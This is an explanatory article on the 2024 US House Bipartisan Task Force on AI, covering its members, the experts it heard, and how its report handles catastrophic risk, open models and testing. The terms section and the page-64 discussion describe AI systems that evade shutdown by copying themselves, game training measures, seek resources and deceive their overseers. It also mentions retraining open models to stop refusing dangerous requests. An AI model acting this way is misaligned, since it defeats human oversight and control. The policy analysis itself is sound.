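# The US House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and catastrophic risk

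## What the Task Force was and why the House set it up

The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 24 members of the US House of Representatives, half Republicans and half Democrats, who spent most of 2024 studying what Congress should do about AI. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, and Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic minority leader, announced the group on 20 February 2024. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. On 17 December the members released a 273-page final report. It contains 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi (2025) count 85 recommendations in *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task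 Force on AI*, an article for the legal site Lawfare.

The report's fifteen chapters range from government use of AI and data privacy to farming, health care and the electricity grid. A small part of it concerns catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to mass death or comparable damage. Some of the most prominent people in the field had publicly raised that possibility the year before, while others thought it far-fetched. The Task Force's members had to decide what to do about it.

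### Mandate and members

Johnson and Jeffries put American leadership first in their instructions. The Task Force was to explore how Congress could keep the country ahead in AI innovation "while considering guardrails that may be appropriate" against current and emerging threats, according to the announcement from Speaker Mike Johnson's office (2024). Politicians in Washington commonly use "guardrails" to mean protective rules, without committing to any particular rule. The two leaders differed in emphasis. Johnson spoke of encouraging innovation, keeping a competitive edge, and thinking carefully about which guardrails might be needed. Jeffries said that certain guardrails "must be put in place to protect the American people", and he worried about bad actors exploiting the technology. Neither the two leaders nor the two co-chairs, who added their own statements, mentioned mass casualties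 or AI systems escaping human control.

The leaders wanted a comprehensive report containing guiding principles, recommendations and "bipartisan policy proposals", which the members would develop in consultation with the committees responsible for each subject. In December, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, from Hakeem Jeffries's office, listed only principles and recommendations, and the finished report endorsed no specific bill.

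Each leader appointed twelve members, and the members together sat on 20 House committees. Obernolte, the chair, had run his own video game company for 30 years and was the only member of Congress with a master's degree in AI, according to *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the Ripon Society's account of a 2024 dinner talk. The society is a policy group with Republican roots. Obernolte called himself "an AI optimist". Lieu, who had studied computer science, said in the February announcement that the question was how to make sure AI "benefits society instead of harming us".

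Johnson also appointed Darrell Issa and Michelle Steel of California, French Hill of Arkansas, Michael Cloud of Texas, Ben Cline of Virginia, Eric Burlison of Missouri, Rich McCormick of Georgia, and Neal Dunn, Kat Cammack, Scott Franklin and Laurel Lee of Florida. Jeffries also appointed Anna Eshoo, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs of California, Yvette Clarke and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, Bill Foster of Illinois, Suzanne Bonamici of Oregon, Don Beyer of Virginia, Haley Stevens of Michigan, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Brittany Pettersen of Colorado. Seven of the 24 members came from California, home to several of the leading American AI companies.

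The group held its first meeting behind closed doors in Johnson's office. Obernolte wanted members to feel comfortable asking questions that might expose "a little bit of hesitancy or ignorance", he said in Fox News' *House artificial intelligence task force chair talks goals, risks for AI*. He said the discussion had covered "the whole spectrum" of AI regulation. His examples were deepfakes (fabricated audio or video of real people) in elections, unfair bias, intellectual property, and whether the United States should license AI broadly, as he said Europe had done, or leave it to the agencies that already regulate particular industries. None of his examples concerned a catastrophe, though somebody may well have raised the subject at the meeting.

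### What a House task force can do

The Speaker of the House normally refers a bill to the standing committee, or permanent panel, that covers its subject, such as energy or the armed forces. The committee may rewrite the bill, send it to the full House, or take no action. Most of the bargaining over a law's content happens at this stage, and committee chairs protect their role in it.

A task force is not part of that sequence. According to *House Practice*, the manual of House procedure printed by the Government Publishing Office, task forces inside committees have no formal recognition or authority unless the House formally establishes them. Those that party leaders create are also informal, as Walter Oleszek of the Congressional Research Service explained in *The Use of Task Forces in the House* (1999). Party leaders created the AI Task Force through a joint announcement and two sets of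 appointments. It could study, listen and advise, but it could not send a bill to the House floor, and no committee had to take up its recommendations.

Leaders use task forces for issues that cut across several committees, and Oleszek describes them as flexible and able to draw expertise from anywhere in the membership. AI is one such issue. Obernolte said afterwards that the breadth of the subject had surprised him, and that "just about every policy committee" would have to act to carry out the report, according to Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI, Bipartisan Task Force* (2025). A temporary group cannot easily match standing committees in continuity or in overseeing how agencies administer the law.

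Committee chairs have also resented earlier task forces. In 1991 Dan Rostenkowski, the Democrat who chaired the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee, complained that "this task force disease has become contagious". House Democrats then adopted a party rule that gave committees at least five legislative days to review any measure a leadership task force produced. Johnson and Jeffries drew the AI task force's members from the relevant committees and told them to consult those committees as they worked, apparently to avoid similar friction. This also gave the recommendations their most likely route into law, because members could take them back to their own committees.

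Some members wanted something stronger than the Task Force. The House can vote to create a select committee, a temporary panel for a single subject, and can choose how much power to give it. The Congressional Research Service (2009) distinguished study committees, which only recommend legislation, from select committees that can report bills to the House, and found that the House had created just four temporary committees of the second kind in 35 years. In February 2025 Obernolte told Axios (2025) that he was pushing for an AI select committee. Bera said that Democrats and Republicans on the Task Force had unanimously hoped for one. The Task Force's work had ended when it delivered its report, as Kudrin and colleagues note, so after that its members' influence depended on whether their colleagues found the report useful. Obernolte described the report as a checklist for future Congresses.

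The report's authority came mainly from agreement between the parties. The Task Force adopted its recommendations unanimously, according to NOTUS's *The Long-Awaited House AI Report Has Lots of Recommendations*, and its members ranged from Ocasio-Cortez on the left to some of the more conservative Republicans in the House. Obernolte wanted that breadth because, he argued at the 2024 dinner, companies invest large sums in AI development and cannot plan around rules that change whenever a few seats switch parties.

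To reach unanimity, the members left specific bills out of the report. Axios (2024) reported on the day of publication that they had kept disagreeing over the bills' language and the exercise had become counterproductive. Obernolte said it was not important for everyone to agree on every aspect of AI immediately, because "we've got some runway" to work through the disagreements. Whether Congress had that time is one of the main points in dispute over catastrophic risk. The omissions also make the report harder to interpret. Where it doesn't mention a danger, the members may have thought the danger remote, or they may have taken it seriously but failed to agree on a response, and readers often can't tell which from the text alone.

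### The setting in 2023 and 2024

The House leaders were responding to about fifteen months of unusual public attention to AI. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it quickly reached a mass audience. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Leading academic researchers signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies building the most advanced systems. Legislators could not easily dismiss a warning that came partly from the companies building the technology, but they could reasonably ask for evidence, which the statement did not provide.

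In the autumn of 2023, Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer held a series of closed "AI Insight Forums" with executives, researchers and advocates. The forums led to a policy roadmap, which a bipartisan Senate group released on 15 May 2024, three months after the House had started its own effort. Critics faulted the roadmap for its lack of specific legislative proposals. When Johnson and Jeffries announced the Task Force, efforts to pass AI legislation had stalled despite a year of high-level forums and proposals, according to Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024). The same story listed fears at the time that AI would make jobs obsolete, upend elections, and "potentially overpower humans and have catastrophic effects".

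One of those fears already had a real example. In January 2024 a robocall with a fake version of President Biden's voice urged people not to vote in New Hampshire's Democratic primary. Within weeks the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone calls, declared calls with AI-generated voices illegal. The episode suited sectoral regulation, the approach that Obernolte favoured and the Task Force eventually recommended, in which existing agencies each regulate AI in their own field and there is no general AI regulator. The episode offered less guidance on catastrophic risk, where there was no incident to respond to and no agency had clear responsibility.

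The executive branch had moved further than Congress. On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions to federal agencies on AI. It created new standards for security, AI-enabled fraud and safety testing, according to Law360's *House Leaders Create Bipartisan AI Task Force*. Its most important provision for catastrophic risk required companies that trained the most powerful models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud computing companies determine whether foreign entities were using their data centres to train AI models.

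Biden's administration also set up the AI Safety Institute, a small body for testing advanced AI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The institute could evaluate a company's model if the company agreed, but it had no power to license models or keep them off the market. In February 2024, the month of the House announcement, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that more than 200 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, were joining a consortium that the institute would run to support the safe deployment of AI.

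Neither the order nor the institute was based on a law written for the purpose. A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order without Congress, as Donald Trump did with Order 14110 when he returned to office in January 2025. His administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anyone in 2024 who wanted safety testing to outlast one administration therefore needed Congress to pass a law, and the Task Force was where the two parties in the House were discussing AI together.

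### Terms used in the dispute

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. In early 2024 the standard example was GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT. It could draft a contract, write software and explain a chemistry problem without separate training for each. A program that only reads X-rays is not a frontier model, however accurate it is. The distinction matters for regulation because the Food and Drug Administration already reviews medical software, but no single agency covers general-purpose models.

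Catastrophic risk comes in two forms. In *misuse*, a person uses AI to do harm more easily. For example, a model might give a terrorist group without trained biologists step-by-step help in producing a dangerous virus. In *loss of control*, an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. For example, it might copy itself to outside computers and keep running after its operators try to shut it down. Governments can use familiar tools against misuse, such as criminal law and controls on dangerous materials, but preventing loss of control depends first on whether engineers can build systems that reliably follow instructions.

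Obernolte drew a similar distinction at the 2024 dinner. He said the country did not have to guard against "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes", alluding to the *Terminator* films, but he did worry that AI, as a productivity tool, would also make people with bad intentions more productive. That worry is a general form of the misuse argument, though his examples were privacy breaches and the spread of disinformation, which are far less severe than mass death. His robots are a caricature of the loss-of-control argument, which does not depend on robots or on malice.

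*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches people at most cognitive work. A single system that could do the jobs of a company's accountant, programmer and lawyer to a professional standard would meet most definitions. Definitions vary a good deal, which is partly why forecasts of when AGI will arrive also vary. AGI is relevant to catastrophic risk because many of those who fear losing control of AI expect the danger to grow as systems approach or pass human ability.

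An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Meta's Llama models are the best-known American example. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it, including by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. OpenAI kept GPT-4's weights private, so people could use the model only through services the company could monitor or switch off. Publishing weights helps researchers and small firms, but a developer who later discovers a dangerous ability cannot take the model back.

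In another early interview, Obernolte told Fox News that some AI problems were pressing, but that there were also medium-term and long-term threats "that don't need to be acted on immediately". Introducing the finished report ten months later, Lieu stressed how little anyone could be sure of, saying "we don't know what we don't know." The 24 legislators who signed the report, including both men, had to weigh uncertain warnings of catastrophe against their wish for the United States to lead in AI.

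## Whom the Task Force heard

According to its report, the Task Force heard from more than one hundred experts. The best evidence of who they were is Appendix II, a four-page list near the end of the report that groups the Task Force's events under 16 headings and names about 58 speakers. The members heard at least some of their guests in private and seem to have published no record of what anyone told them, so most of what outsiders can learn about the evidence comes from this list.

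### The list of speakers

The figure of "over one hundred experts" could still be right, even though the appendix lists only 58 names. The Task Force met 25 times in 2024, according to Ripon Society, and an appendix of this kind can easily leave out people who briefed staff, sent written comments or accompanied a named speaker. Individual members also gathered material on their own. Ami Bera, a doctor, sent a request for information to health care organisations, as Kudrin and colleagues note. The members also consulted the standing committees. When the co-chairs later introduced a bill based on the report, they referred to "numerous" discussions with stakeholders, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, but this does not settle the count.

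At least one meeting is missing from the appendix. In the week before publication, the Task Force met the technology team preparing for Donald Trump's return to office, as Obernolte confirmed in FedScoop's *House AI task force releases final report*. The text was probably close to final by then, and a transition team is not an expert witness in the usual sense. But because the appendix is incomplete, readers can't use it to show that the Task Force never heard from a particular person.

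None of the 16 headings mentions catastrophic risk, loss of control or AGI. Both the headings and the report's chapters are arranged by policy field. This suited members who came from many committees and the sectoral approach that Obernolte preferred, but it also meant that a danger without an obvious committee or agency had no session of its own.

In the Senate, by contrast, Chuck Schumer devoted one of his nine AI Insight Forums in 2023 to risk and "doomsday scenarios", and the roadmap that followed in May 2024 mentioned AGI. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Max Tegmark (2024), a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale dangers from technology, welcomed the senators' recognition of "the risks from AGI and other powerful AI systems".

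The missing heading is weak evidence that House members had no interest in the subject. Before the Task Force first met, eight of its members described their priorities for TIME's *How a New Bipartisan Task Force Is Thinking About Artificial Intelligence*. All eight were worried about deepfakes in elections. Two of them, the Republican Scott Franklin and the Democrat Don Beyer, also said the group should spend some time on existential risks from future systems. Beyer, who was studying for a master's degree in machine learning, argued Congress could not ignore the possibility while serious researchers feared it, even if the odds were one in a thousand. Sara Jacobs, another Democrat, thought attention to "that big risk" was distracting people from harms already occurring. Ted Lieu, the co-chair, had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction. Members could therefore have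 raised catastrophic risk at any session, whatever its title.

### Where catastrophic risk could come up

Some sessions gave more of an opening to raise catastrophic risk than others. The Task Force held roundtables with seven prominent people in and around the AI industry, a panel on open and closed models, and a panel that included Elham Tabassi of the AI Safety Institute. The twelve guests below are about a fifth of the names in the appendix, and several had taken a clear public position on catastrophic risk by 2024.

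| Guest | Role | Public position on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Worried: signed the 2023 extinction statement |
| Jack Clark | Co-founder, Anthropic | Worried: told the UN Security Council in 2023 that governments could not leave AI to companies alone |
| Alexandr Wang | Chief executive, Scale AI | Spoke mainly about military competition with China |
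| Tom Siebel | Chief executive, C3 AI | Not clearly in either camp |
| Aidan Gomez | Chief executive, Cohere | Sceptical: thought talk of doomsday could distract governments from nearer harms |
| Marc Andreessen | Venture capitalist | Dismissive: wrote that slowing AI would cost lives |
| Max Tegmark | President, Future of Life Institute | Very worried: campaigned for a pause on the most powerful systems |
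| Nik Marda | Mozilla | Known for supporting open models rather than for a view on catastrophe |
| Irene Solaiman | Hugging Face | Known for work on how developers should release models, including the risks of release |
| Tim Fist | Institute for Progress | Took advanced AI risks seriously; worked on policy for AI chips |
| Helen Toner | Georgetown University | Worried: urged legislators to take the companies' pursuit of AGI seriously |
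| Elham Tabassi | AI Safety Institute | Worked on measuring AI risk; not a public advocate for either side |

The seven roundtable guests held a fairly wide range of opinions but came from a narrower range of occupations. Altman, Clark and Tegmark had publicly warned of disaster, Andreessen had ridiculed such warnings, and Gomez had played them down. Five of the seven helped run companies that sold AI products or services, and Andreessen invested in such companies. Only Tegmark came from a university and a nonprofit.

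The industry guests had commercial interests on both sides of the argument. Altman combined his warnings with a proposal that the government license the most powerful AI, and developers of open models suspected that licensing would shut out smaller competitors. *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (Axios, 2024) reported their complaint early that year that supporters of closed models had played "an outsized role" in the policy debate, and noted that Altman had testified to Congress the previous May and met dozens of lawmakers. Andreessen had the opposite incentive, since tighter rules could reduce the value of the start-ups in which he invested. These interests don't show that any of them argued in bad faith, but they gave members good reason to want evidence from people who would neither gain nor lose from a new law.

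Tegmark's views would have been the hardest to fit into the Task Force's plan of work. In *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*, submitted to one of Schumer's forums, Tegmark (2023) distinguished narrow systems, controllable general-purpose systems, and systems too far beyond human ability for people to control. He thought existing agencies might cope with narrow systems after minor changes to their rules. He wanted a central federal authority for general-purpose systems because they cut across the agencies' fields, and he would have refused licences for uncontrollable systems until developers could show adequate protection. He also quoted Altman's remark from January 2023 that the bad outcome was "lights out for all of us". If Tegmark repeated these views to the Task Force, members heard a direct objection to sectoral regulation from someone they had invited.

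The panel on open and closed models took up a more concrete question, whether developers should publish model weights. Because a developer cannot take back published weights, anyone who fears that a future model could help a terrorist make a weapon has a strong reason to care about publication. Marda and Solaiman worked for organisations that support open software, and Solaiman's employer, Hugging Face, runs the best-known website for sharing open models. Toner had served on the OpenAI board that briefly removed Altman in November 2023. Fist had studied the chips used to train large models. Governments can track these chips more easily than software. Members could therefore hear the case for openness and a serious account of its dangers in the same sitting.

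Tabassi could have offered something closer to evidence. Before she joined the AI Safety Institute, she led NIST's work on its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations on finding and reducing the risks of their AI systems. The institute did not sign its first agreements to test models from OpenAI and Anthropic until August 2024. If Tabassi spoke to the Task Force before then, she could have explained how the institute planned to test models, but she would have had few results from the companies' newest ones.

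The Task Force heard from people who took catastrophic risk seriously, including some of its best-known guests. The appendix doesn't show how much time they spent discussing the subject.

### Closed meetings

In spring 2024 the co-chairs intended to hold both public and private sessions. Obernolte told Fox News that he expected "a hearing or two" on each of the main subjects. He was inclined to keep the early sessions closed so that lawmakers and witnesses could speak more freely, then move to a more public phase with the usual witnesses and questions. He and Lieu described a similar plan in The Washington Post's *House AI task force leaders take long view on regulating the tools* (2024). Obernolte wanted open meetings as well as closed ones "to make sure that we're being transparent with the public".

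The co-chairs knew that secrecy could lose them support. Some senators had already criticised Schumer for closing his forums to the public, and he had replied that Senate committees had held many open hearings on AI. The House group could make the same defence, since House committees were holding public hearings on AI throughout this period.

The public phase does not appear to have happened, at least in the form Obernolte described. No transcript or recording of a Task Force session seems to be available, nor any press report of a formal hearing. A small open session on farming or banking might have gone largely unnoticed. But reporters would almost certainly have covered a public session with Altman or Andreessen, so the Task Force probably met both men in private.

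The AI Task Force was an informal group, so the House rules for standing committee hearings did not apply to it. Those hearings are normally open, witnesses submit written statements in advance, and the committee keeps a transcript. Witnesses from outside government must also disclose certain federal grants and contracts.

Meeting in private had advantages. Few members of Congress know much about machine learning, and a legislator who fears looking foolish on television may never ask whether a chatbot could help someone make a virus. Company executives may also speak more candidly about their products' weaknesses when competitors and reporters are not listening. Candour from both would have been especially useful on catastrophic risk, because there was little public evidence in 2024 and the companies held much of the evidence that was not public.

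Nobody outside the room could check what the guests claimed. Independent researchers had no chance to disagree if an executive told members that his company's safety tests were adequate, and sceptics couldn't respond if someone gave members a frightening forecast with little evidence behind it. Voters can't tell which members pressed the guests on catastrophic risk.

The Task Force said little publicly about its work until the end. Late in 2024, a representative of Lieu told Laptop Mag for *In 2024, Uncle Sam's AI task force deliberated while worries proliferated* (2024) that the office could not comment before the report came out, and Obernolte's office also declined to give a statement. On a Politico podcast in September, Obernolte had said that the group was "well along" in its work and that he expected Congress to pass a few AI bills a year for the next ten years. These general remarks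 did not cover the evidence members had heard.

In April 2026 members of a House Oversight subcommittee held a private roundtable on AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, a press account reposted by Dave Min's office, quoted several of them by name. Eric Burlison, a Republican who had served on the Task Force, opened with praise for the industry. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he did not trust Congress to act and imagined looking back in ten years to find "the house is on fire". No similar account of the Task Force's own roundtables seems to exist, though even one would show a good deal about how its members reacted to warnings of catastrophe.

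### Reports of Altman, Andreessen and Tegmark in Washington

The three best-known guests left plenty of traces in Washington, though none of these traces describes a session with the Task Force.

Altman met Speaker Johnson at the Capitol on 11 January 2024, about six weeks before the Task Force was created. Altman and Johnson's office both told Reuters that the two had discussed the risks of AI (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, US House Speaker Mike Johnson discuss AI's risk*, 2024). In April he returned to Capitol Hill to discuss AI policy, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that journalists saw him leaving the office of Todd Young, a Republican senator who worked on AI. Altman evidently had several ways to reach legislators, so even a detailed account of his roundtable would not show whether a particular member had picked up an idea there, in an earlier meeting, or from his public testimony.

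In May 2024, Andreessen talked with Biden administration officials about the future of technology. That December he told the journalist Bari Weiss that the meetings had been "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024). He came away believing that the officials wanted tight government control of AI, and he said this played a key role in his decision to endorse Trump. This is one side's recollection, given after the election. Because it concerns the executive branch, it doesn't show what he told the Task Force, how its members answered, or whether those who met him in Congress found his alarm about regulation more persuasive than his dismissal of AI risk.

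Tegmark's position is easier to document because he publishes it. His submission to Schumer's closed forum in October 2023, to which Andreessen was also invited, is on his institute's website, so anyone can compare what he asked the senators to do with their roadmap. His session with the House members seems to have left no such document. He may well have made the same points to both chambers, but AI models and politics changed even in the seven months between the forum and the Senate roadmap, and he could have changed his emphasis for a House audience with a Republican majority.

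### Who may have persuaded whom

The finished report may not show which guests influenced the Task Force. Its members recommended sectoral regulation, which resembled neither Altman's licensing proposal nor Tegmark's central authority. As Kudrin and colleagues point out, they also stopped short of recommending restrictions on open-weight models, which Andreessen and the supporters of open models would have welcomed. On the surface, the guests who worried most about catastrophe lost the argument.

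The members' earlier statements make that inference doubtful. Obernolte was already treating Europe's comprehensive AI law as a cautionary tale in March 2024, when the Task Force had barely begun to meet. Lieu said in the same interview that there would be no "5,000 page bill that deals with 57 topics", and expected several bills over a number of years. Andreessen did not need to persuade a chair and co-chair who already held that view. The report's approach also suited committee chairs, who stood to keep control of AI in their own fields. Because several groups wanted this outcome for different reasons, it is weak evidence of which of them had the most effect.

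A member might also have left the roundtables more worried about loss of control and still signed a report that did little about it, because the members had agreed to publish only what all of them could accept. Beyer and Franklin had wanted the group to spend time on existential risk from the start, and both signed the report. Nobody outside the group can say whether they pressed for stronger language and gave way, or decided from what they heard that the report's language was strong enough.

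Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and former physicist, told FedScoop that earlier drafts of the report had been "more restrictive in singling out individual pieces of legislation", while the final version mostly flagged issues that Congress might want to take up. His remark establishes only that the text became less specific as the members negotiated. Comparing the drafts could show whether a bill on dangerous AI capabilities was dropped, but the Task Force does not appear to have released them.

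Obernolte and Bera looked back on the Task Force's work before an audience in early 2025. According to the Ripon Society, Bera said that "the more questions we asked, the more questions we had" and that he had hoped House leaders would turn the Task Force into a select subcommittee. In the society's account, neither man named a witness who had changed his mind about catastrophic risk.

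## What the report says about advanced AI

The report has no chapter on advanced AI, but discusses it in several policy chapters, a footnote and two appendices. The longest continuous discussion is the chapter on open and closed systems, which takes up seven of the report's 273 pages and is mainly about whether developers should publish their models.

| Pages | Part of the report | What bears on advanced AI |
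|---|---|---|
| 23–30 | Federal preemption of state law | Recommends a study of existing rules before Congress decides whether to override state AI laws |
| 39–53 | National security | Recommends continued oversight of policy on autonomous weapons |
| 64 | Research, development and standards | Mentions "theoretical safety concerns", with a footnote to a paper on catastrophic risks |
| 65–66 | Research, development and standards | Describes weaknesses in AI testing; two sentences on the AI Safety Institute |
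| 74 | Research, development and standards | Recommends support for evaluation standards |
| 155–161 | Open and closed systems | Discusses cyber and weapons threats; makes four recommendations |
| Appendix IV | Areas for future work | Lists 15 subjects, without AGI or loss of control |
| Appendix VI | Definitions | Explains why "frontier AI" is hard to define |

The report's cover letter lists the number of recommendations as 85, but the text contains 89. Steptoe's *Summary of the Bipartisan House Task Force Report on Artificial Intelligence* uses the first figure, and the Computing Research Association's *Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Releases Wide-Ranging Policy Report* (2024) uses the second. The discrepancy does not affect the passages on advanced AI.

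### Open models and weapons

The chapter on open and closed systems (pages 155 to 161) covers the gravest threats the members discussed, which are cyberattacks and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Both are forms of misuse, and they appear in this chapter because a developer cannot cut off an attacker who runs published model weights on their own computers.

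The chapter's focus on the decision to publish a model also limited what the members considered. A terrorist could misuse a private model through the company's website, a foreign government could steal the weights of a model that its developer never meant to publish, and an AI system could escape its operators' control inside the company that built it. These dangers do not depend on the decision to publish, so the chapter was a poor place to deal with them.

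The members described advanced cyberattacks that use AI as "largely speculative". Criminals were already using chatbots in 2024 to write more convincing fraudulent emails, but the members' doubt concerned more difficult work, such as finding an unknown flaw in a well-defended network and exploiting it with little human help.

The chapter relies on the idea of *marginal risk*, the risk that a model adds beyond what existing technology and other models already allow. For example, a model that explains how a toxin affects the body adds little risk if any university library has a textbook with the same explanation. But a model that can look at a failed laboratory procedure and tell an untrained person what went wrong may add a great deal, because a textbook can't do that. Under this approach, a legislator who wants to restrict open models must show that publishing them makes an attack more likely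 or more damaging, not only that an attacker could use one.

The task force's members did not think anyone had shown a need to restrict open models, and they proposed no restrictions. They recommended encouraging innovation and competition in developing AI models, focusing on demonstrable harms and physical threats, evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats according to capability, and continuing to monitor the risks of open models.

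The recommendation on CBRN threats is the report's most specific advice about a danger that could kill large numbers of people. Judging threats by capability means asking what a model enables someone to do, regardless of its size, its price or the company that made it. A small model trained on biological data could cause more concern than a much larger one that writes marketing copy. The members did not say how much capability would be too much, or which agency should decide.

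The task force's recommendation to keep monitoring open models suggests that its members had not ruled out that publishing them could become too dangerous. But they set no trigger, such as a test result or a type of incident, that would lead Congress to reconsider.

### "Demonstrable harms, not speculative harms"

The report's best-known phrase on this subject, its advice to address "demonstrable harms, not speculative harms," is easy to misapply. It appears on page 154, in the chapter on content authenticity, and concerns synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video made or altered with AI. There, a demonstrable harm would be a fake intimate picture of a real person or a cloned voice used to steal money. A speculative harm might be a general collapse of public trust in photographs.

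Page 154 therefore does not show that the members dismissed AI catastrophe as speculative. The parallel advice on open models, on page 161, would better support the argument that the Task Force gave little weight to catastrophic risk.

The advice has different effects in the two chapters. Fake intimate pictures already have victims, so a legislator can find out who suffered, how the offender made the picture, and whether the law offers a remedy. Waiting for evidence of that harm does little damage, because the evidence already exists. A pandemic started with the help of an AI model could be proven only after people had begun to die.

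The recommendation on page 161 avoids part of this difficulty by covering physical threats as well as demonstrable harms. A threat can exist before anyone is hurt, so a legislator could read the recommendation as permitting action against a model that had given dangerous help in a test. That reading fits the advice to evaluate CBRN threats by capability. However, the text does not clearly rule out a stricter reading of "demonstrable" that requires an actual victim.

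### Safety concerns and the problem of testing

The members came closest to discussing loss of control on page 64, in the chapter on research, development and standards. They mentioned "theoretical safety concerns" there and cited the paper *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* in footnote 49.

In a 2023 paper, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of the Center for AI Safety sorted catastrophic risks from AI into four groups: malicious use, such as bioterrorism; an AI race, in which companies or countries deploy unsafe systems because they fear falling behind; accidents inside the organisations that build AI; and "rogue AIs", systems that people can no longer control.

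The paper gives reasons why an AI might go rogue, acting against its operators' wishes without anyone intending it to. Engineers train a system to score well on some measure of success, and it may find ways to raise the score that its designers did not want. Its goals may shift as it learns and adapts. It may also acquire money, computing power or influence because these are useful for almost any goal, and it may deceive people who would otherwise stop it. The Task Force's own text leaves out this argument, but footnote 49 cites the paper, which explains it fairly fully.

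The word "theoretical" could mean that nobody had yet seen such harms, which was true of AI catastrophe in 2024, or it could suggest that the concerns were remote or academic. The phrase alone doesn't show which the members meant, and members who disagreed about the danger could all accept it. Beyer and Franklin had wanted to spend time on existential risk and could point to the footnote, while colleagues who thought the subject a distraction could cite the word "theoretical".

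Word searches are a poor measure of how seriously the members took catastrophic risk. In footnote 49, "catastrophic" is part of a title that other people wrote. A search for that word could miss the report's most direct treatment of mass death, in the chapter on open and closed systems, which refers to weapons of mass destruction by the abbreviation CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

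On pages 65 and 66, the members described the weakness of AI evaluations, the tests that developers and outside experts use to learn what a model can do and how it behaves. Testing a general-purpose model is harder than testing most products. An engineer can load a bridge until it bends and knows beforehand what kind of failure to look for. A model such as GPT-4 accepts any request a person can type, so testers can try only a tiny fraction of them. The test questions may also have been in the model's training data, which makes its score overstate its ability.

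Testers can also miss a dangerous ability because they did not find the right way to ask for it. If a model fails to give useful help with a pathogen, that shows only that it failed on the testers' questions in the time they had. A more skilled user, or one who alters an open-weight model, might succeed. A model's failure in such a test is therefore weaker evidence of safety than its success would be of danger.

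The advice on open models is harder to follow because judging CBRN threats by capability requires reliable tests, and the members had acknowledged that such tests were immature. A lack of demonstrated danger could mean that a model was safe or that nobody had tested it well enough. The members did not explain how legislators should tell which was the case.

On page 74, the task force called for support for evaluation standards, which would let different laboratories test models in comparable ways. Members could support this whether they feared catastrophe or doubted it, because better tests would help show who was right. It is probably the report's most useful recommendation for dealing with catastrophic risk, though standards take years to develop and companies don't have to follow them unless a law or contract requires it.

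The report covers the AI Safety Institute in two sentences, on pages 65 and 66, although the institute had published its first results on a model from Anthropic in November 2024. That left little room to discuss whether Congress should give the institute its own legal basis, a question the members could have addressed without endorsing a bill.

### Weapons that choose targets, and state laws

The national security chapter (pages 39 to 53) covers *autonomous weapons*, which can select and attack targets without further human involvement once someone has activated them. Defense Department policy requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The task force recommended that Congress continue to oversee the department's policies on these weapons, and that the United States support international cooperation on military uses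 of AI.

An autonomous weapon can kill the wrong people while working as its designers intended, for instance because it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. Loss of control is a different problem and can happen with software that has no connection to a weapon. The two problems overlap when an armed system behaves unexpectedly and nobody can recall it in time. Oversight of the Defense Department could catch that case, but it would not cover a private company whose research model began acting against instructions.

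The preemption chapter (pages 23 to 30) is about whether federal law should override state law on AI. A state can act on catastrophic risk when Congress does not, and California nearly did. Its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against mass casualties and similar disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, less than three months before the Task Force published its report.

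The members took no position on whether Congress should allow or forbid state laws of that kind. They recommended a study of the federal and state rules that already applied to AI in different sectors. A study made sense for sectors such as banking and health care, where many rules existed and might conflict, but it was less useful for frontier models, which had few rules to compare. Leaving the question open also left states free to legislate, whether or not all the members wanted that result.

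### What the appendices include and leave out

Appendix IV lists 15 areas for future work, including biotechnology and critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Each of these two areas could involve a catastrophe. A committee studying AI and biotechnology would probably have to consider whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and one studying critical infrastructure would have to consider cyberattacks.

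The report's list of fifteen subjects to study does not include AGI or loss of control. This omission is more revealing than most of the others in the report, because adding a subject to the list would have committed the members to very little. Unsurprisingly, they avoided endorsing a licensing system or a testing requirement, which would have forced them to settle their differences. Either nobody asked to add AGI or loss of control to the list, or someone did and the group could not agree even to that.

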